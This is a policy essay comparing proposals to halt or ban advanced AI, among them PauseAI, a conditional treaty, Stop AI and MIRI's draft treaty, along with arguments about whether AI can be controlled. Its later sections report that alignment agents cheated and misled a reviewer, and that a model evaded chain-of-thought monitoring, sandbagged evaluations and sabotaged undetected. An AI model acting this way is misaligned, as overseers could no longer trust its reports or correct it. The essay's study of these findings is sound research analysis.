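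The charge of concealment therefore seems weak. The word "temporary" is still a problem, because PauseAI only hopes the halt will be temporary, and its proposal also covers the case where it isn't. Most people would expect a temporary pause to have an end date, or at least good odds of ending, and PauseAI offers neither. "Conditional halt" would be more accurate, though it would make a weaker slogan.

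### A treaty that begins with permission

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, shares many of PauseAI's fears but would let developers continue until someone found a reason to stop them. It published the idea in Time magazine in 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which reproduces the article, argues that alignment research has progressed much more slowly than AI itself. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, developed the proposal in 2025.

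Under their treaty, government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Developers above the threshold would have to let the institutes examine their models, including the inner workings, at intervals during development. Auditors would also check each company's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused. Unlike some earlier plans, this one has no exemption for an international laboratory.

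If nobody decides anything, PauseAI's halt continues, whereas the conditional treaty's rule on pausing implies that no halt begins. But Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. They don't say what happens if the institutes are not convinced that a model is safe but have not determined that it is dangerous. That could easily be the usual result, because the UK's institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe.

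Evidence of danger is also hard to obtain. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model able to answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. A similar trial for loss of control is hard to think of, because a clear positive result might mean that control had actually been lost.

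The treaty's safety standard may be its most useful idea for a restart. The institutes could require developers to show that risks stay below a stated level, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of keeping each reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. With a hundred reactors at that limit, the country would expect one such accident a century. Engineers can meet this kind of limit without proving that nothing will ever go wrong. Regulators would presumably set a far lower limit for an accident that could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability for an AI system.

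The recommendations contain no separate rule for ending a pause, so presumably the institutes would have to reverse their finding. The evidence they would need depends on whether the pause covered one model or the whole field. The treaty's provisions refer to pausing the development of a particular model, in which case the developer could fix it or start on another. But the Existential Risk Observatory's own summary describes a proposal to pause AI when the institutes judge that its risks have become unacceptable. To lift a pause on the whole field, the institutes would need evidence about systems that nobody had built yet. They would face the same difficulty as PauseAI's agency, but with more capable models already in use.

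## Stop AI: a permanent ban because safety cannot be shown to last

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no condition under which work could restart. The group defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person in every domain.

Stop AI has few supporters. When one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026 for blocking the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, about 20 members gathered at San Francisco's City Hall that morning, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. About 400 people marched that July for a milder demand, that each developer promise to pause if its rivals do, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). But Stop AI makes an unusually direct argument for a permanent halt.

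### What the ban would cover

The ban would begin far below AGI. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, starting with any neural network that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Since better algorithms would make that limit obsolete, the group wants to cut it to 10¹² FLOP and phase out everything above it. It would rather do this quickly because it thinks a collapse of infrastructure would be better than extinction.

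The lower figure is probably a mistake. Stop AI compares it to the computing power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations a second. Watson's figure is a speed, but a training limit counts total operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the limit in a thousandth of a second. The limit would therefore leave hardly any room for the specialised tools that Stop AI wants to allow.

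Stop AI proposes a new American agency to protect the public from AI. Its staff could not benefit from AI's development and would have to understand the technology well enough not to rely on companies' reports. Those requirements seem sensible, but the most important one is that staff believe nobody can ever control an AGI. Stop AI thinks anyone else would fail to take the steps a permanent ban needs. A researcher who found a way to control an AGI would then have to take it to officials whose jobs required them to believe this was impossible. Congress could still repeal the ban, but the agency's experts would be the people least likely to recommend it.

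### The argument from "forever"

Stop AI's reasoning takes up only a few sentences of its proposal. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Extinction is irreversible, so nobody should build smarter-than-human AI without proof that it will never want something that leads to human extinction.
2. Any experiment covers a limited time and a limited range of circumstances.
3. No experiment can therefore prove that such a system will stay safe forever.
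4. *The no-other-proof premise:* nothing else can prove it either, now or later.
5. Nobody should therefore ever build such a system, and governments should ban it permanently.

The claim about experiments is hard to dispute, since a system that behaves well for ten years may behave badly in the eleventh. But this alone can't justify a ban. The argument also depends on how much proof developers owe everyone else, and on whether they could get that proof without experiments. Stop AI (2025) addressed the first question in a press release, placing the burden of proving "absolute safety" on the developers.

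Stop AI says much less about proofs that don't rely on experiments. Its proposal goes straight from the lack of experimental evidence to the conclusion that nobody should ever build AGI, though mathematicians routinely prove things without experiments. Without the premise that such a proof is impossible, the argument supports only a halt until somebody finds one, which is close to what PauseAI asks for.

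### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent years trying to show that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects arguments for this from several fields, mainly that such a system would be unpredictable and unexplainable.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can always predict what a superintelligence will decide. If someone could, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be at least as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

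The proof seems sound, but it is about decisions, while safety is mostly about outcomes. The paper itself acknowledges that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict her moves, but he can predict that he will lose. Similarly, if people knew that a superintelligence wanted them to flourish, they might be able to predict that they would, without foreseeing its actions. They would need to know what it wanted, though, and the proof doesn't establish whether they could.

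*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy wrote with Mario Brcic, holds that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete account of one answer from a large neural network would list billions of multiplications, which nobody could follow. Any account short enough to read leaves something out, and it might leave out the part that matters. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve a system by reading explanations of its decisions. However, an inspector may only need to know whether the system is planning to deceive her, and a short answer to that question could be accurate.

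The survey defines uncontrollability as the claim that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues for this claim partly with a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying, and disobeying means doing what it was told. No system can therefore obey every possible order.

Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this paradox applies to any sufficiently complex agent that somebody tries to control explicitly, including a human being. A sergeant can't get a soldier to carry out that order either, yet armies control their soldiers well enough to fight wars. The paradox shows that perfect obedience is an incoherent idea, but it gives us no particular reason to fear AI.

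### Rice's theorem and a program designed for checking

Yampolskiy draws his most technical support from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and can't compute. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Whether a program ever prints the number seven is one such property. If safety is another, there can be no universal safety test.

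The proof builds on an earlier result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If a perfect safety checker existed, someone could take any harmless program, add a harmful instruction at the end, and check the new program. The harmful instruction would run only if the original program finished, so checking whether the new program is safe would also determine whether the original finishes. Since no procedure can do that for every program, a perfect checker can't exist.

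In a paper that got a lot of press attention in 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that their theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, while a developer needs a proof about only one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though they have no procedure that settles every mathematical statement. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified, and they can write a program in a way that makes such a proof easier.

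Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so a proof about the system would have to cover all of those programs too. CSER replied that engineers could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That was a fair answer in 2021, but the restriction would be a bigger sacrifice now, because developers sell AI agents largely on their ability to write and run code. A system limited to running code that somebody had already checked would be much less useful.

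Yampolskiy's answer is, in effect, that the one program would not stay the same. A proof about a program released in March might not apply to what that program had become by June. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said developers want a "perpetual safety machine", which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. It could never make a mistake, however much it improved itself, whoever interacted with it or hacked it, and whatever new data it met. He had made the same comparison two years earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. *On Controllability of AI* also stresses that verification is limited because any person or program that checks a proof can make mistakes, so each checker needs another checker, without end.

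This seems a good reply to anyone who offers a proof about today's code as a permanent guarantee. But it is no longer a theorem. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the conservation of energy, and Yampolskiy has no comparable law that a permanently safe program would break. Engineers might prove that a program can never change a certain part of itself, or that it can only build successors that pass the same check. Nobody has come close to doing this for a capable general system, and trained models are about as far as one could get from a program designed to be checked. CSER itself conceded that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question, but the practical difficulty, which is much harder to measure, might still prove impossible to overcome.

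Not everyone who accepts the impossibility claims wants a permanent ban. Sawsan Haider argues, partly from the halting problem, that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, and concludes that people should stop pursuing complete containment and put the resources elsewhere. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* predicts that AI will become uncontrollable but calls for a stop only until people have had "a necessary safety conversation". Yampolskiy's own 2020 paper discusses partial bans and narrow AI, and treats safer AI as a worthwhile goal even if completely safe AI is unattainable. Stop AI's conclusion also requires the premise that AI can never be safe enough unless it is completely safe.

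### No technology is safe forever

One objection to Stop AI's standard is that nothing meets it. Nobody has proved that vaccines, dams or aeroplanes will never cause a disaster, and a society that demanded such proof would have none of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements, yet countries still hold elections because an imperfect system can be good enough.

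*On Controllability of AI* replies that partial safety makes no sense when the danger is extinction. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that we must succeed on the first try. It justifies a far stricter limit on risk than regulators apply to aeroplanes, but not obviously a limit of zero, especially if Bostrom is right that a safe superintelligence could reduce other dangers.

The word "forever" matters to the objection because small risks accumulate. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity each year. Over a thousand years the chance is about 10%, and over ten thousand it is about 63%. Any constant risk makes disaster almost certain in the end. But if the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and fell by 1% every year, the total over all future years would never exceed 1%. A developer could therefore keep the total risk low forever without reaching zero in any year, as long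 as the yearly risk kept falling fast enough. Whether it would fall is an open question. People might find and repair flaws as they gained experience, or the system might become harder to understand each time it changed.

A permanent ban has the same problem, since it also has to last forever. If there were a 1% chance each year that some government or company secretly broke the ban and succeeded, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63%. No experiment could show that the ban would hold. Stop AI could fairly answer that even a ban that was eventually broken would have delayed the danger for a long time and given people those extra years. That is a good reason to prefer an imperfect ban to none. But a developer who breaks a ban in secret may well be more reckless than one who works in the open under supervision.

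When Info-Tech Research Group asked Yampolskiy why he didn't put the chance of catastrophe at 100%, he answered that one of his proofs might not be solid and that other people might discover the flaw. So it seems a ban should include some way to respond if they do. A halt with an extremely demanding restart condition would protect people just as well for as long as his proofs held. Companies would probably lobby to weaken the condition, which might worry Stop AI, but they would also lobby to repeal a permanent ban.

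### Why one test can satisfy one side and not the other

Even if both sides gave up on absolute proof and agreed to rely on tests, they could still disagree about the results, because the conclusions people draw from a test depend partly on what they believed before it.

In an example with invented figures, a test passes 90% of safe designs and 10% of unsafe ones. An optimist thinks half of the designs developers submit are safe. Out of 1,000 designs, she expects 450 of the 500 safe ones to pass, along with 50 of the 500 unsafe ones. So 450 of the 500 designs that pass are safe, and a pass raises her confidence that a design is safe from 50% to 90%.

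A pessimist thinks that only 5% of designs are safe. Out of the same 1,000, he expects 45 of the 50 safe designs and 95 of the 950 unsafe ones to pass. Only 45 of those 140 are safe, so a pass raises his confidence that a design is safe from 5% to about 32%. He and the optimist agree on how good the test is and neither has made a mistake, but she may be ready to consider restarting while he still expects the design to be unsafe.

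Now suppose the law requires 99% confidence before work can resume. If the test must still pass 90% of safe designs, the optimist needs a test that passes only about 1 in 110 unsafe designs. The pessimist needs one that passes only about 1 in 2,100, which is roughly nineteen times as strict. Even 99% confidence falls far short of the absolute safety that Stop AI demands, since it leaves a 1% chance that the design is unsafe.

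Repeating the original test would close the gap quickly if each pass were independent evidence. Three passes would take the optimist beyond 99%, and four would be enough for the pessimist. Even someone who initially gave the design a 1 in 10,000 chance of being safe would need only seven. But the passes probably wouldn't be independent. A model that can recognise one test and behave well for it can probably recognise the next, so the pessimist might learn almost nothing from the fourth pass that he hadn't learned from the first. Better evidence would have to come from tests that a deceptive model fails even when it recognises them, perhaps ones that examine its internal workings.

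People who put the chance of safety at exactly zero will stay at zero whatever the test shows. Stop AI comes close to requiring this of its agency's staff. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the case for catastrophe is itself unfalsifiable. That criticism is fair against anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour as evidence of danger and its good behaviour as evidence of concealment, but less fair against a pessimist who can say which result would change his mind. Both sides could write down such results before anyone runs the test, though Stop AI could not list any because it has said that no experiment would be enough.

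### Reasons that would survive a solution to alignment

Stop AI is also concerned about mass unemployment, concentrated power, and the loss of human decision-making. These concerns could support a ban on AGI even if developers solved alignment. Some of the group's demands apply to present-day AI, including a ban on mass surveillance with AI and on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

Stop AI expects AGI to take most jobs, and many people who enjoyed their work would lose a purpose as well as an income. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, because mass unemployment could result from the technology working as intended. Stop AI points out that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

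The usual reply is that governments could tax the owners of the AI and pay everyone an income. That would deal with poverty, unless the owners became powerful enough to refuse to pay, but it wouldn't give anyone a purpose. Plenty of people find one in retirement, though, and a society might learn over a few generations to live well without jobs. Unemployment therefore seems a better reason for a long delay than for a permanent ban.

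Protecting jobs may not even require a ban on building AGI, since governments could restrict how employers use it. Stop AI has a similar proposal, which would let the members of a profession protect their jobs by voting to forbid an AI tool for a given purpose. But the people the profession serves would have no vote. If radiologists voted against a tool that found tumours they had missed, their patients would be harmed.

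**Concentrated power.** Stop AI warns that AGI could permanently destroy democracy, and Yampolskiy discussed the prospect of digital dictatorships in an interview with Triggernometry (2026). Solving alignment could make this danger worse. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems reliably did what he intended, he would need far fewer of them and could stay in power without their consent.

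Some AI developers share this fear. In a June 2026 post quoted in Financial Express, Amodei wrote that rapid progress in AI creates "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". He still opposes a stop because he fears authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. Stop AI plans to win a ban in the United States by getting 3.5% of the population to protest peacefully, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments won't listen. It admits this may not work. If it didn't, a ban in the United States alone could leave the most dangerous governments with the most powerful systems.

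A worldwide ban would avoid that, but somebody would have to enforce it, and Belrose's worry about a global enforcer applies more strongly if the ban is permanent. Concentrated power is a strong objection to building AGI under present institutions, but a weaker objection to ever building it, because institutions can change.

Stop AI believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". Alignment research could not resolve this objection, because even an aligned superintelligence would surpass human thought.

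*On Controllability of AI* uses a self-driving car to illustrate what people might lose. When a passenger tells the car to stop, a car that obeys him literally stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. One that works out what he probably wants pulls over at the next rest area. One that acts on its own view of what is good for him might take him to the gym without waiting for an order. As the car relies more on its own judgement, he may be better off, but he decides less. People living under a superintelligence that cared about them might likewise be healthy, rich and safe, but have nothing important left to decide.

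If a superintelligence were right nearly every time, people might keep the legal right to overrule it but never have a good reason to use it. One reply is that people already delegate decisions to doctors and pilots without feeling that they have lost control of their lives, but they can change doctors and can usually understand roughly what the doctor is doing.

Others don't share the wish for humans to stay in charge. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* describes superintelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", suggests that people may have a duty to create them, and opposes any ban on the research. Someone who does want humans in charge is unlikely to be persuaded, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

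A more awkward reply is that a permanent ban also takes a decision away from future generations. Stop AI defends its demands partly as the will of the public. It cites 2023 polls in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence and 72% wanted AI development to slow down, and it concludes that the majority wants development to stop. But people who want development to slow down may not want it to stop, and polls from 2023 can't show what people will want in 2123.

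Stop AI can answer that a later legislature could repeal the ban, whereas people who had handed their decisions to a superintelligence might never get them back. That seems right, and it is a good reason to wait while people are unsure. But it is a better argument for a ban that each generation must renew than for one that lasts until it is repealed. A deadlocked legislature could let a renewable ban lapse by accident, though, and Stop AI would presumably consider that too great a risk to take just to give each generation a vote.

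## The MIRI treaty: a halt measured in decades

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants a halt nearly as strict as Stop AI's, but it hopes people will one day build superintelligence. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable until developers can continue safely. The team thinks this could take decades.

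### What the treaty would stop

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, member countries would also have to prevent work that materially advances towards one.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and set them low to allow for better algorithms.

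The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable, just as more compute can. An international office would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose systems, ways of training them on scattered chips, and the design of faster AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

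Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares stress this on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that most people wouldn't notice the ban, except that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". Most of the public might not notice, but thousands of researchers would have to change fields.

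### Finding the chips

Anyone with more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two training limits, and how soon a government could find and register those clusters.

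| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have registered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

On these estimates, governments would find most clusters at about the time their owners could first finish an illegal run, which leaves little room for error. The draft also gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, though its own table suggests the smallest ones would take until the second year.

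Satellites can easily find the largest data centres by their size, waste heat and power lines. To find smaller ones, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, payments to owners who come forward, and whistleblowers. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would supply a thousand hidden clusters of a hundred chips, each able to exceed the upper limit in four months.

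Once the chips are in a known building, inspectors have to check what the chips are being used for. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still couldn't tell how the chips were being used, the owners would have to switch them off. Training runs between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would first check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

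Research is much harder to monitor, since satellites can't detect a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI.

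Any member could ask for a surprise inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council approved by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, the countries most able to cheat, and either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its own intelligence agencies.

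If a country tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. They could do this even to countries that had never joined the treaty, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 article. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that carrying on as now is worse because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

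### What would end the halt

The treaty would have no expiry date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it then worked on superintelligence, so leaving the treaty wouldn't free it from the halt.

Members would meet every three years to review whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, but they wouldn't have to consider whether superintelligence had become safe to build. The treaty's technical staff could propose higher training limits, but either the United States or China could veto them. Both would have to agree to any amendment, and other countries could only make recommendations. The halt would therefore continue until both governments agreed to relax it, and the articles don't specify what evidence they should look for.

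In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues give more detail about when the restrictions might be lifted. They suggest that the conditions might include a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several years, agreement among experts on methods that work for superintelligence, strong government controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. The paper's conditions are more attainable than the proof of permanent safety that Stop AI demands, because people could recognise a good record. But the conditions are only suggestions, and future governments could ignore them.

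The word "premature" in the paper's title implies that a right time may come. The last stage of the paper's roadmap is the "safe implementation of superintelligence", which nobody who wanted a permanent ban could accept. Advocates of a short pause would object to the length of the halt. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think alignment could take much longer, and that governments would need years to deal with the other problems even if alignment were solved sooner. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten.

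The halt might also end for a worse reason, which is that it is failing. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of dropping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to build it, work would resume regardless of how much progress researchers had made on alignment.

### Whether present methods could align a superintelligence

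Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The treaty paper makes the weaker claim that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time and can't be confident of success.

Since nobody can read a goal in a model's weights or set one by hand, developers can't be sure how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that companies still can't stop their models from lying to users, cheating on tasks or letting users bypass their safeguards. Developers who can't solve these easier problems seem unlikely to solve the harder ones that may appear only once a model is too powerful to correct.

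Defenders of present methods can reply that those methods can make progress without fixing every fault. But the case for the treaty doesn't depend on the book's stronger claim. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it, so evidence that alignment is going fairly well wouldn't change their minds unless it showed that the risk was far below 10%.

A short pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself, but MIRI's team calls counting on that an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic released in August, tested a modest version of the idea. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds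 of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and power seeking.

The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and built on whatever worked. Chen and colleagues scored the methods on three to five tests for each kind of misbehaviour and kept a further test hidden from the agents. A method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one of the scored tests.

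According to Anthropic, the agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also helped on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from six experienced researchers. But this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

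In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one, which is roughly what people would have to do with a superintelligence. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the early Opus, scoring 156 to its 158 on a general index of capabilities, while the difference between people and a superintelligence would be far larger.

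The agents also had tests to work towards, but Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may have no test, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to have studied. Other failures may appear only during tasks that take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, and MIRI's team would surely agree. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which weakens the case for handing alignment research to such teams.

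The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the time they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that future models' attempts may not.

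OpenAI reported a step in that direction the following month. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile".

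OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. The evasion happened mostly when testers had told the model to evade, so it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. But the evasion makes the good results less reassuring, because a model that hid its faults could score just as well. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

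Other developers may make this harder. Astra uses a looped design, which runs information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts expected rivals to copy the technique and take it further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

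After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. In the same assessment, it found that biased reasoning, one of the faults involved, had become less common in its production models over time.

These results are evidence against the view that present methods achieve nothing. They do less to rebut the paper's weaker claim, because developers are getting better scores while finding it harder to know what the scores mean. All of these models are also weak enough for people to catch and correct, so no experiment on them can settle whether the same methods would work on a system able to overpower its makers. A series of experiments could still be informative, especially if weaker models kept aligning stronger ones as the gap between them grew, and tests of the models' inner workings confirmed the results.

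Researchers could do some of this work under MIRI's treaty. Half an hour of training on one of the chips that Chen and colleagues used takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, thousands of times below the level that requires approval. The treaty's limits on research could be a bigger obstacle, because a better way of training models to behave may also work better for training them to do everything else.

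### Smarter people as the way out

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a halt could or should last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on their book's website, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would evade the ban. They also think humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

The best plan Yudkowsky and Soares can think of is to use the halt to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology. They want researchers who make far fewer errors than today's, who would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it would, and who would never accept a false theory just because everyone around them believed it. Such people might have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first try.

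Yudkowsky and Soares say genetic engineering could produce significantly smarter people if the halt lasts for "multiple decades". If scientists needed ten years to develop a safe method, the first children needed 25 years to grow up and train, and they then took 15 years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last 50 years. A treatment that worked on adults would be quicker, but nobody has one with anything like the necessary effect. Many countries also forbid parents from having children from edited embryos, and governments might have to lift those bans before they could end the halt on AI.

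Even if the biology worked, smarter researchers might discover how to build a superintelligence before they discovered how to align one. They might also be as impatient and competitive as anyone else. If they claimed to have solved alignment but nobody else could follow their argument, ordinary officials would have to decide whether to trust them. That is uncomfortably similar to trusting a clever AI, though people have much more experience judging other people, and enhanced researchers from rival countries could check one another's work.

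Enhancement is more a way of producing researchers who might be able to meet a restart condition than a condition itself. A treaty couldn't sensibly say how intelligent researchers must be, and the existence of smarter ones wouldn't make any system safe. The conditions suggested in the treaty paper don't mention enhancement, and ordinary researchers could in principle meet them. But if Yudkowsky and Soares's best plan calls for much more capable scientists, they presumably have little hope that the present ones will succeed. They want the halt to end and can describe how it might, but for most people now working on AI it would probably amount to a permanent stop.

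### Whether the halt could last that long

A halt of several decades would have to remain effective as algorithms improve. The treaty paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

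Governments could lower the training limits to keep up, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips, from sixteen to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments ever to register every chip. Eventually even consumer computers would be dangerous. The team is unsure whether anyone could monitor them, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

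MIRI replies that this is why the treaty has to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual rate, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 42 years instead of four, which is nearly the half-century in the example above. Nobody knows whether the restrictions would slow progress that much. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so a ban on funding and publication would probably discourage them. Those who continued would have less compute to test their ideas. But people would retain what they already know, and alignment research might itself reveal ways to build AI with less compute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a partial understanding of language models would make them much more efficient long before it was good enough to align them.

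AI agents are a newer problem. The treaty was drafted in 2025, when existing models didn't seem capable of speeding up AI research very much, so it concentrates on training and mostly lets people keep running the models they have. By April 2026, frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents in the August study improved training methods with half an hour on one chip per attempt, and similar agents might look for more efficient algorithms. Inspectors who track where human researchers work wouldn't find these agents. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need to control how people use such models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring than the draft provides for.

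The voting rules also make it hard to keep the limits up to date. In an emergency the head of the technical staff could lower them at once, but only for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower. Requiring consensus prevents either country from loosening the halt alone, but it also lets either one block a tighter limit. If the two governments could not agree, the limits would stay in force while better algorithms steadily made them less effective. It would be safer for the limits to fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to leave them unchanged.

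## Bostrom's timing model: what delay and a permanent stop would cost

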